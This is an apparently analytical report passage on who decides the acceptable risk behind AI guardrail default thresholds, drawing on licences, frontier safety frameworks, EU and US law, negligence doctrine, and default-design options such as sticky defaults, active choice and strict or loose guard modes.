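Deployers may change any value in an open-source tool, and the usual licences leave them responsible for the consequences. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers NeMo Guardrails, makes users solely responsible for deciding whether the software is appropriate for them and disclaims most liability. LiteLLM's maintainers take a similar position on administrators who never set a master key. Google's ShieldGemma team told deployers to set their own thresholds.

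Nuclear regulation supports this view better than the licences do. ONR places the main responsibility for safety on the organisation that holds the site licence, which cannot delegate it. Designers, manufacturers and contractors have responsibilities too, but these don't relieve the licence holder of its own. ONR also expects operators to have their own risk criteria, which may but need not match ONR's. It says its figures are an aid for inspectors and have no legal status. British regulators have published carefully reasoned numbers, but they don't want operators simply to adopt them.

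Many deployers don't face the outside review that nuclear operators do. Running a nuclear plant in Britain requires a licence, and the licence holder must produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its operations are safe. Inspectors then assess it. A developer can put a guardrail in front of a chatbot in an afternoon. Some deployers do have legal duties, which the next section covers, but most need no one's approval for a threshold.

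Permission to change a setting is little help to a company that can't tell which value is better. A two-person company may have no labelled messages and nobody who knows how to analyse them. A licence can determine whether a maintainer has to compensate a deployer, but it doesn't provide the information needed to choose a value, and the bank's customers didn't agree to the licence.

### The case that nobody decides

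Everyone involved can act reasonably without anyone deciding how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a model maker publishes a classifier and advises users to pick a threshold that fits their purpose. A library maintainer needs a value for the code to run, so they enter 0.5 and assume that serious users will change it. A developer at a bank sees 0.5 in a well-known library and assumes that somebody tested it. The bank's risk officer approves the guardrail without seeing the threshold. None of them has compared the harm of missing a scam with the harm of turning away a customer.

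The earlier evidence includes gaps of this kind. Some AI agents delete data without approval because the host and the tool each leave the approval check to the other, and some households assume that the technician secured the router. Ziosi and colleagues report that no standard way exists to list the parts an AI system depends on or to assign responsibility where those parts meet. They add that the usual roles overlap, since companies such as Microsoft and Google both produce models and provide services built on them.

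An investigator could test this explanation by asking each party for a document, written before launch, that states how much harm is tolerable and why. If none of them had one, nobody set an acceptable level of risk in the sense that HSE did. I expect this to be the usual result for guardrails, but no one seems to have done such a survey.

An unstated risk tolerance still has effects. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research organisation SaferAI argues that companies without an explicit tolerance set one implicitly through the safeguards they choose, which makes it hard for outsiders to examine. Similarly, a bank that keeps a default threshold acts on the cost ratio behind it, even if none of its managers would agree with that ratio. It may be true that nobody chose the threshold deliberately, but that is not an adequate explanation for a customer who has lost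 money.

### The case for inheriting

Maintainers often know far more about attacks than deployers do, and a deployer who tunes a threshold on too little data can end up with a worse one. Suppose the bank labels 1,000 of its own messages and finds ten harmful ones. If the guardrail catches seven, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The bank would have little idea whether a threshold of 0.4 was better than 0.5, whereas a maintainer with thousands of labelled attacks could measure the difference. For a small company, keeping the default may be the most responsible choice.

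But the same 1,000 messages include 990 harmless ones, enough to measure a false positive rate of around 7% to within about two percentage points. So the bank can easily estimate how many of its own customers a default would block, and rely on the maintainer for evidence about attacks. It can compare thresholds this way only if the maintainer publishes detection rates at several of them, and few maintainers do.

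Knowing a lot about attacks doesn't tell a maintainer how much a missed one matters to each deployer. Keeping a tool's default setting works best when nearly every deployer would weigh misses against false alarms in the same way. For example, hardly any honest customer sends strings of gibberish, so most products can block them with little effect on legitimate use. Products differ much more in how they weigh these errors for self-harm or financial advice, and a maintainer can't resolve that difference with better data.

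### Dividing the responsibility

Each of these answers is partly right. In products that nobody has tuned, the maintainer has set the level of risk, but probably nobody has judged whether that level is acceptable. I think the deployer should make that judgement, because it chose to offer the product and is usually the only party able to find out what harm the product's errors cause.

A deployer's obligations to its users should depend on what it is able to do. A bank can label messages, measure the classifier's errors on them and write down how many it will accept. A two-person company can at least record which default it kept, in which version, what evidence the maintainer gave and who approved it. This record takes a few minutes to write and lets someone revisit the decision when the product or the classifier changes.

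The more users rely on a maintainer's judgement, the larger the maintainer's share of the responsibility. A company that markets a guardrail to beginners and calls a value "recommended" has invited them to trust that value, whatever the licence says about liability. A volunteer who publishes a weekend project can't reasonably be expected to produce a safety case, but NVIDIA, Meta and Google have the resources to publish the error rates behind a default and state the uses they had in mind.

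Asking companies to publish their reasons for a number might lead some to stop releasing free tools. This is a serious concern, since many small deployers would then have no filter at all. But publishing reasons is a much smaller burden than accepting liability for every product that uses the number, and NVIDIA already publishes some of its reasons.

### Do leading AI developers inherit their tolerance too?

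Several companies that make guardrails also publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most capable models. These companies employ specialists and the potential harm is enormous, so a stated level of acceptable risk should be easier to find in these frameworks than in a chatbot's settings file.

SaferAI assessed twelve such frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, and none documented a process for setting it. Some described the outcomes they want to prevent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For misuse, xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks.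 But neither framework clearly states what probability of such an outcome the company would accept. HSE's limits, by comparison, are probabilities of a defined harm, so an operator can check a calculated risk against them.

No company in the assessment set a clear, measurable target for its safeguards against misuse. SaferAI's example of such a target is that jailbreaks succeed less than 1% of the time. The table shows how four companies behind tools in this report scored on risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the assessment that includes risk tolerance.

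| Company assessed | Tool from the company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama Guard | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | ShieldGemma (Google) | 21% |
| Microsoft | Fairlearn | 13% |
| NVIDIA | NeMo Guardrails | 11% |

The scores cover published commitments about catastrophic risk, so they don't show how an engineer at NVIDIA chose a jailbreak threshold. A company may also do more internally than it publishes. SaferAI's comparison with nuclear power and aviation is demanding too, because those industries had decades of operating experience to base their limits on. Still, deployers shouldn't assume that a large AI company's default reflects a carefully worked-out risk tolerance when the same companies haven't published one for their most dangerous models.

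Ziosi and colleagues point out that the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in aviation, so companies don't choose the limit themselves. Under American rules, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

By contrast, several AI companies tie their risk tolerance to what their rivals do. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added a provision that lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding on deployment. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the same model could pass once a rival had released an equally capable one. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond some baseline. In the version of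 Anthropic's policy that SaferAI assessed, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection.

A company that uses such a clause lets its competitors partly set its risk tolerance, somewhat as a deployer adopts a library's default of 0.5, but it does so deliberately and for a stated reason. One company's restraint may prevent very little harm if attackers can already use a rival's poorly protected model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards.

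The baseline can rise over time. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, ten releases could raise the risk to about 2.6 times the original level, even if every company follows its own rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and note that companies also use other baselines, such as human performance or their own previous model. A relative standard can be designed to prevent this increase. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to add no more risk than the existing state of the art, so the permitted level can stay the same or fall but not rise. An absolute limit like HSE's would also stop the increase.

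Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

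SaferAI credits Anthropic with explaining the change at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, which weakened parts of their frameworks without clear justification. Critics can therefore dispute Anthropic's reasons, much as Barnes disputed HSE's limit. But an independent regulator decided how to respond to Barnes's findings, while Anthropic's critics have to persuade the company to tighten its own rules.

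## What do laws and standards require of defaults?

The law mostly does not specify what a guardrail's inherited threshold should be. Laws that tell companies which default settings to ship deal with security and privacy. AI risk laws do address harmful outputs and unfair decisions, but they leave companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Four sets of rules address defaults directly: the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Article 25 of the GDPR, the UK's ban on universal default passwords, and secure-by-design guidance from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.

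| Rule | Who must comply | Unpaid maintainers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected hardware and software | Exempt if they don't monetise the software | Reporting duties apply; the secure-by-default duty starts on 11 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 25 | Organisations that decide why and how to process personal data | Not bound as maintainers | In force since 2018 |
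| UK password ban | Makers, importers and distributors of connected consumer devices | Not bound unless they supply devices | In force since April 2024 |
| CISA guidance | Nobody | Not bound | Voluntary |

### Secure by default

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and, where the assessment shows it is relevant, ship the product "with a secure by default configuration". Users must be able to reset the product to its original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree to different terms for a tailor-made product. If a manufacturer thinks a requirement doesn't apply, it must justify this in its technical documentation. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

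The act rarely specifies what a secure setting is. One exception is automatic security updates, which must be on by default where applicable, with an easy way to opt out.

The duty is clearly meant to prevent defaults like LiteLLM's old one, which gave every request administrator rights if the gateway had no master key. A threshold for harmful content is different, because a chatbot that explains how to run a phone scam has not caused an incident in the legal sense. The act defines cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption from an incident, which in EU law means an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services.

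Prompt-injection filters are a less clear case, because the attacks they look for can make a model leak data. The maker of such a filter might even have to consider whether it is an intrusion detection system, which needs a stricter assessment under the act.

Coverage also depends on how the bank offers its chatbot. The act excludes websites that don't support a product's functions, but it includes a remote service that a manufacturer develops for its mobile app if the app needs that service to work. The act could therefore cover the chatbot in the bank's app but not the same chatbot on its website.

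One provision could discourage manufacturers from loosening defaults in response to complaints. A software update counts as a "substantial modification" if, among other things, it increases cybersecurity risk, and the manufacturer must then meet the act's requirements for the modified product. An update that only reduces the risk doesn't count. So from December 2027, loosening a security default could require a new assessment, while tightening it usually would not.

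Products already on the market by then must meet the secure-by-default duty only if their makers substantially modify them, so the oldest settings may remain in use longest, as with BT's routers.

### The lighter rules for open source

The act covers open-source software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. It doesn't cover software that its maker doesn't monetise, or people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for. Accepting donations without intending to make a profit is not commercial. Selling support for more than it costs can count as commercial, as can giving away a platform to sell other services through it.

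This makes a large company's free tool harder to classify than a volunteer's. The classification of NeMo Guardrails would depend on how closely the library is tied to the products NVIDIA sells. The European Commission adopted guidance on such questions on 27 July 2026, but it is not legally binding (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). In *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a review for a French open-source site, Fermigier thinks the guidance and the final text spare individual contributors and projects that make no money.

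The act also creates a category for open-source software stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report some vulnerabilities and incidents. It doesn't have to ensure that the software has secure defaults, and authorities can't fine it for breaking the act.

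Official and community sources give different impressions of when stewards must start reporting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes the duties of manufacturers and stewards together and gives only one date, 11 September 2026. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026), from a foundation for open-source security, gives 11 December 2027 as the start date for stewards. The legal text supports the later date, because it sets an earlier start for the article on manufacturers' reporting but not for the separate article that extends reporting to stewards.

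Responsibility for an open-source component's defaults therefore usually falls on the company that builds it into a commercial product. That company must exercise due diligence, and the act's introductory text suggests ways to do so: looking for a CE mark (a manufacturer's declaration of conformity), reviewing the history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases, and running extra tests. Only the tests are likely to reveal a bad default. For example, a missing master key doesn't count as a vulnerability under LiteLLM's security policy, so a database search would probably miss it.

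The act also lets makers of commercial open-source products on its "important" list, which includes password managers and firewalls, assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation. That documentation must include the risk assessment, so the public would see some of the reasoning behind the product's security settings.

It is too early to measure the act's effect on defaults. In June 2026, OpenSSF warned that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the compliance deadline and unready for it (Muncaster, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*). Fermigier reports that the EU had published no harmonised standard for the act by mid-September. Once the EU lists a technical standard of this kind, companies that follow it can presume that they comply with the law. The European Commission had planned the first standards for the third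 quarter of 2026 and expects more in October 2027.

### Privacy settings and passwords

Article 25 of the GDPR requires that, by default, an organisation processes only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. This covers how much data the organisation collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps the data and who can see it. The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The GDPR only encourages software makers to design products that help controllers comply.

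The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default*, from the board of European data protection authorities, applies the duty to settings that controllers can change as well as those that users can. Under the guidelines, controllers who use third-party software should also assess it and switch off functions that have no legal basis or don't fit their purpose. This is the clearest legal answer to who is responsible for an inherited setting. The bank can't defend a default that stores every customer's message indefinitely by saying it came with the library.

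Article 25 has little bearing on missed scams because it gives the bank no reason to flag more messages. If the bank's staff read flagged messages, the rule might give it a reason to flag fewer, since a lower threshold would expose more customers' messages to staff.

Regulators enforce the article. In 2023 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €345 million, in a decision that found the company had made children's accounts public by default. *How Can Governments Regulate Default Settings to Unlock User-Friendly Features?* (Mirza, Giardini and Buza, 2025) cites the case as an example of an interface that nudged users toward less private settings.

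Britain's rule is narrower and much easier to check. It bans universal default and easily guessable passwords on connected consumer products, according to the UK government's page *Regulations*. Manufacturers can still set a default password if it is unique to each unit. ITPro's *Everything you need to know* gives the maximum penalty as £10 million or 4% of revenue. A connected doorbell sold with the password "sk-1234" would break this rule, but the rule doesn't cover LiteLLM because it is not a consumer device.

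*The UK Bans Default Passwords* (Schneier, 2024) notes that California passed a similar ban in 2018 and argues that such laws benefit people everywhere. This makes sense if manufacturers would rather sell the same version of a device everywhere. The bans' effect is plausible, but no study appears to have compared the share of devices with universal passwords before and after either one.

In their 2023 secure-by-design guidance, CISA and its partner agencies ask software makers to take responsibility for customers' security and to ship products that are safe without extra work or charges. Makers often publish a "hardening guide" that explains how to make a product safer after installation. CISA suggests replacing it with a "loosening guide" that explains how to relax safe settings and what risks this creates. The guidance isn't binding, and neither is CISA's 2024 pledge, in which companies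 promised measurable progress on goals such as reducing default passwords.

Other rules have had mixed effects on defaults. EU law requires websites to get consent before using non-essential cookies, which makes "no tracking" the legal default. Mirza and colleagues describe how companies responded with banners that ask for consent before people can use a site, much as American banks pressed customers to accept overdraft fees. By contrast, when Apple made every app ask permission to track users, only 4% of American users and 12% of users worldwide agreed. Apple's rule wasn't a law, but it shows how much the design of a permission request can matter. The rule also helped Apple's own advertising business, and competition authorities in several countries investigated it.

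### "Acceptable" risk in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the main European law on harm from AI systems. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and credit. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that puts such a system on the market, to identify foreseeable risks, estimate them, and reduce them as far as technically feasible through design. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

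The article doesn't define how much risk is acceptable or assign anyone other than the provider to judge it. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, although authorities can check it later. The article does require providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, so a provider must set its own thresholds before it sees the results.

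Leaving the number open is defensible, because one figure couldn't suit both an exam-marking system and a credit model, and a limit set in 2024 might already be out of date. But it also lets two providers of similar systems choose very different limits and both claim to comply. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that a draft of the law set an unworkable test by requiring risk to be reduced "as far as possible". They preferred a test of reasonableness, which would weigh costs and benefits openly.

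The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed them, mainly because harmonised standards weren't ready. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies need the standards to turn legal requirements into working processes.

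The finished standards may still contain no figure for acceptable risk. ISO 14971, the long-established risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify levels. The general AI standards, ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management and ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems, also leave the level to the organisation. Ziosi and colleagues add that these standards mostly predate general-purpose AI, whose uses are much harder to list in advance.

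The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers, so that the providers get the information they need to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt. A provider that used LLM Guard therefore couldn't rely on this rule to make Protect AI explain why it chose a default of 0.5.

One part of the AI Act now depends on how well a filter works. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break the ban without intending such use. According to Cooley, this happens when the output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent it reliably.

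The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices. The ban applies to outputs that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification". Stable Diffusion's users could remove its filter by editing the code, and regulators will have to decide whether such an edit is significant. They will also have to decide how often a filter can fail and still be adequate, because the ban doesn't set a maximum failure rate.

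### American rules for AI risk

The United States has no general federal law on acceptable AI risk. Its best-known guidance is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The framework is voluntary and "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST treats tolerance as dependent on context and expects it to change over time. Where no established guidelines exist, NIST tells organisations to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. It also notes that industry norms can influence what an organisation tolerates, so a common default can affect a formal risk assessment by shaping those norms.

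California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding but applies to very few companies. It requires developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. Developers must explain in it how they set thresholds for identifying models that could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law sets no limit on how likely such an event may be. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

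SB 53 requires frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A practice can therefore gain some legal weight if enough companies follow it. But the law is about catastrophic risk, and it doesn't apply to a bank that adds a guardrail to a chatbot, because the bank is not a frontier developer.

### What the bank's chatbot has to comply with

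EU law leaves a gap around harmful answers from a bank's customer-service chatbot. Suppose a European bank keeps a library's default threshold of 0.5 and its chatbot helps a fraudster plan a phone scam. The Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't treat the answer as a security incident. The GDPR would apply to how the bank handles the messages, but not to the advice. The AI Act's high-risk duties wouldn't apply even after 2027, because answering customers' questions isn't a high-risk use, although assessing their creditworthiness is. The bank would mainly have to tell customers that they are talking to an AI.

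Banks also have their own regulators, who can ask about the controls on any system a bank relies on. A shop or small software company usually has no such regulator.

The EU linked the Cyber Resilience Act to the AI Act at only one point. A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, and documents this in its declaration of conformity, also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The provision explicitly excludes accuracy and robustness, the properties that a classifier's threshold affects most.

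Lawmakers have prescribed defaults for content filters in a few areas. Britain's Online Safety Act, for instance, requires platforms to keep pornography from children. For adults, governments more often require controls that users can adjust. Mirza and colleagues attribute this partly to concerns about free speech, since people may see default filtering required by the state as censorship. They also warn that a badly chosen mandatory default can do a lot of unintended harm because people seldom change defaults.

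### Could a default count as reasonable care?

Where no statute sets a limit, a court may have to decide whether a company was negligent, or failed to take reasonable care. American courts often hear evidence about custom, meaning what others in the same business normally do. In 1903 Justice Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that the standard is reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually meet it.

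The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper*, from 1932. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. The tug crews had no working radios, so they missed weather reports that would have led them to seek shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time. The court still found the tugs unseaworthy, because radios were cheap and reliable, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a new precaution.

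The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats following custom as evidence of reasonable care and departing from it as evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive.

A deployer sued over a message its guardrail missed could argue that it used a well-known tool at the usual setting. This argument would carry some weight, since a jury might think it sensible to trust a maintainer that knows more about attacks than the deployer does. It would be stronger if the maintainer had published error rates for a similar use and the deployer had read them.

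In most cases, though, the evidence for such a custom would be weak. The company would have to show that the custom exists, and nobody has counted how many products run at 0.5. Custom is persuasive because it reflects the experience of many people who had reason to think about the danger, but deployers who inherited 0.5 from the same library add no such experience.

A lawyer for the injured person could also use the tool's documentation against the company. If it includes advice that deployers choose their own thresholds, as Google's and NVIDIA's does, the lawyer would ask why the company ignored that advice.

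Hand later expressed reasonable care as a comparison. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he wrote that a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L.

This is close to Elkan's rule for thresholds. Take the hypothetical guard from earlier, which caught 70% of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones at 0.5, but caught 85% and wrongly flagged 8% at 0.1. In 100,000 messages of which 1% are harmful, the lower threshold would catch 150 more harmful messages and wrongly block 5,940 more harmless ones. By Hand's test, staying at 0.5 is negligent if

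5,940 × C_FP < 150 × C_FN,

or if a miss is more than about 40 times as bad as a wrong block. That could easily be true of a suicide risk and false of an insult. Juries rarely do such sums, but the example shows why the same default could be reasonable for one company and negligent for another.

No published decision appears to have treated a guardrail's default threshold as the standard of care. The nearest precedents are two cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, one against a company that kept insecure defaults and the other against a company that shipped them. The FTC accused the hotel group Wyndham of leaving default logins on its servers and allowing easily guessed passwords; one system accepted "micros", the name of the software's developer, as both username and password. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead in 2015, and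 Wyndham settled. A year later, the FTC brought a case against ASUS for selling routers that all had "admin" as both login and password, and ASUS also settled.

Similarly, the payment card industry's security rules, a private standard that binds businesses through their contracts, have long required them to change the passwords and security settings that vendors supply.

These examples concern passwords, and everyone agrees that a public password is unsafe. The FTC's 2023 complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is more relevant to thresholds. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged many customers. The FTC alleged that the company hadn't tested the technology's accuracy before using it or asked the vendor about it. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using such systems. A company that relies on an inherited threshold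 in its defence is most vulnerable to the same charge of failing to check.

Classifier scores have already appeared in a lawsuit. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that its moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 with a score above 50% and 23 above 90%. OpenAI denied responsibility. The allegations concern a commercial system, but they suggest how a conventional threshold such as 0.5 could help a claimant, who could cite each score above it as a warning that the company missed.

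In Europe, industry custom will matter less for some kinds of harm. As the Cyber Resilience Act's introductory text explains, the EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by an unsafe product even if they weren't at fault. The directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will consider what safety people were entitled to expect, not whether the company did what its competitors did. Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its product is liable for damage caused if it makes the product unsafe. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the victim of a phone scam.

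Custom could also discourage deployers from choosing better thresholds. In *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)reasonable Care* (2008), Gibson argues that cautious people take more care than the law demands, courts then treat their behaviour as customary, and the legal standard rises. A default could have a similar effect without anyone being especially cautious. If lawyers saw 0.5 as the safe choice, a bank that chose 0.7 because its tests supported it would have to defend that decision after any missed scam, while a competitor that had never tested anything could say it had followed normal practice.

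## How could safety defaults be set better?

Laws seldom specify a number, so maintainers need another way to choose one. In the 2000s, Jay Kesan and Rajiv Shah proposed a framework for setting software defaults. It starts from what users would want if they understood the setting. Maintainers should depart from that when the setting affects other people, or when users know too little to protect themselves. They can also ship no default and require users to choose, which makes most sense when users' needs differ so much that no value suits most of them.

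Kesan and Shah's example of a badly set default was Apple's AirPort Extreme, a wireless router whose firewall let some incoming traffic through unless the owner changed a setting. Apple learned only after the release that experts favoured having the firewall on. The framework's first step can therefore fail just because nobody consults experts.

The user of a guardrail is harder to identify. An informed developer at the bank might want a threshold that produces few complaints, while the bank's customers also care about scams that the filter misses. Harm to customers is a reason to depart from the developer's preference, but it doesn't always favour a stricter filter, because customers also suffer when the filter blocks a harmless question. A maintainer can use the framework to decide whose interests to consider, but can't use it to set a threshold without knowing whether the next deployer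 is a bank or a crisis line.

### Making a default harder or easier to leave

Maintainers also decide what someone has to do to change a default. *Regulating Opt-Out* (Ayres, 2012) calls these conditions "altering rules". The article is about contract law but takes many examples from software. It describes a "sticky default" as a middle option between an ordinary default, which is easy to change, and a mandatory rule, which nobody can change.

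A worked example shows why the middle option can be best. One hundred pairs of people are signing contracts. Eighty pairs would each gain $5 by leaving the default, and the other 20 would each gain $100, but each departure does $25 of harm to outsiders.

| Cost of leaving the default | Pairs that leave | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | All 100 | −$100.00 |
| $5.01 | The 20 that gain $100 | $1,399.80 |
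| $100.01 | None | $0 |

A guardrail could work similarly if it required a written reason before anyone loosened a threshold. Developers seeking a slight convenience might not bother, while those with a serious problem would write the reason. But the people who stay motivated enough to write one are those who gain a lot by leaving the default, and they may also do the most harm. American banks, for example, willingly paid to move their heaviest overdraft users off a protective default.

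Hurdles also stop working when people get used to them. Ayres quotes the line "We overwarn in Windows programs" from Microsoft's design guidelines, which recommend confirmations that require thought. One suggestion is to add the word "anyway" to the button, so that the user notices there is a reason to stop. Habit should be less of a problem for thresholds than it was for the approval prompts in coding agents, since a developer might change a threshold only twice a year.

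According to Ayres, a hurdle to changing a default is more likely to be worthwhile if changing the default by mistake does more damage than keeping it by mistake, if the hurdle mostly stops mistakes, and if it adds little work. A gateway's master key easily meets these conditions. NVIDIA's length-per-perplexity check probably doesn't, because a deployer who keeps that default blocks about 7% of harmless prompts, so it should be easy to change.

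Ayres also suggests that when a court announces a default rule, it should add a footnote with wording that would get future parties a different result. A maintainer could similarly print, next to the default threshold, the line that changes it and the error rates at two or three other values.

Making safety defaults harder to change has limited effect in open-source software, because users can delete the obstacle. It would mainly affect people who were not determined to change the defaults.

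### Shipping no number

In an active choice, the tool has no default and the user must pick a value before continuing. Microsoft's Fairlearn has no recommended fairness threshold, and AISIX, API7's gateway for AI traffic, now ships its semantic filter without a threshold.

That filter compares each message with a list of examples. An embedding model turns the texts into lists of numbers, and the filter measures how similar the numbers are. A deny list blocks messages that closely resemble an example, while an allow list blocks messages that don't. API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* explains that the open-source gateway now rejects a settings file that includes a list of examples without a similarity threshold.

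The old default was 0.75. In September 2026 API7 scored 250 test messages with each of five embedding models. The results for English messages and an English deny list, rounded to two decimals, show why no single value would do:

| Embedding model | Median score of an attack | Highest score of a harmless message on a related topic | Highest score of an unrelated harmless message |
|---|---|---|---|
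| text-embedding-3-large | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| bge-m3 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

At a threshold of 0.75, a deny list would have missed more than half of the attacks with every model. On an allow list, the same threshold can be far too strict. In API7's example of a customer-support filter, genuine support requests scored between 0.309 and 0.574, so a threshold of 0.75 would have blocked them all. A threshold of 0.55 lets every harmless message through with the first model in the table but blocks 55% of them with the last.

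Requiring a number also helps administrators notice when a threshold is missing. In earlier versions of one open-source gateway, a policy with an empty threshold field could appear as active on the dashboard while it screened nothing. The gateway now does not start without a threshold, which is inconvenient but alerts the administrator to the problem.

Choosing a threshold takes effort, and some users will borrow a number instead. The data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn, for example, took 80% from another toolkit. Readers of API7's guide could easily do the same with its sample threshold of 0.47, which was measured for text-embedding-3-small. With the last two models in the table, some harmless messages unrelated to the deny list score above 0.47. API7 warns readers about this, but people who copy sample code may not read the warning.

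Other users will enter anything that makes the software run. The guide tells users of the open-source version to start with a placeholder and a monitoring mode that records scores without blocking. This is good advice for a team that later replaces the placeholder and turns on blocking, but a team that doesn't will have a filter that never blocks anything, which is worse than a mediocre default.

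Active choice therefore suits cases where a wrong number is worse than a delay and the user has some way to find a better number. A maintainer who ships no default number should give users a way to measure what it should be.

### Naming levels of strictness

Many developers could say whether they want a strict or a permissive filter, even if they couldn't choose between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5. Qwen3Guard, a family of open guard models from Alibaba, lets them choose between a strict and a loose mode. It labels content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", which means that the harmfulness depends on the context or on the policy. Strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe.

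The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the team assigned the "controversial" label. The team split its training data in half. It trained a strict model and a loose one on each half, by varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples, and used both to label the other half. It marked an example "controversial" when the two models' labels differed. The label therefore marks cases near a classifier's boundary, which are not necessarily the cases that people disagree about. For example, a bank and a school might disagree about a message that both models labelled safe.

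Still, the choice of mode matters a great deal. On prompts from Aegis, a dataset labeled with a strict definition of harm, the largest model had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, which is labeled more permissively, it had 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The headline average of 90.0 for English prompts uses whichever mode did better on each of seven datasets. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, which is closer to what deployers can expect if they pick a mode without testing it.

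Other tests give conflicting evidence about which mode makes the better default. The Qwen team got much better results in strict mode on a set of multilingual prompts. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper on a competing guard, reports that the same Qwen model averaged 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode across another multilingual comparison.

The Qwen team suspects that datasets differ because some makers let borderline prompts through and rely on the model to answer safely, while others prefer to stop risky prompts at the start. As a rule of thumb, a deployer can check prompts less strictly if it also checks the model's answers, as a bank might do with its chatbot.

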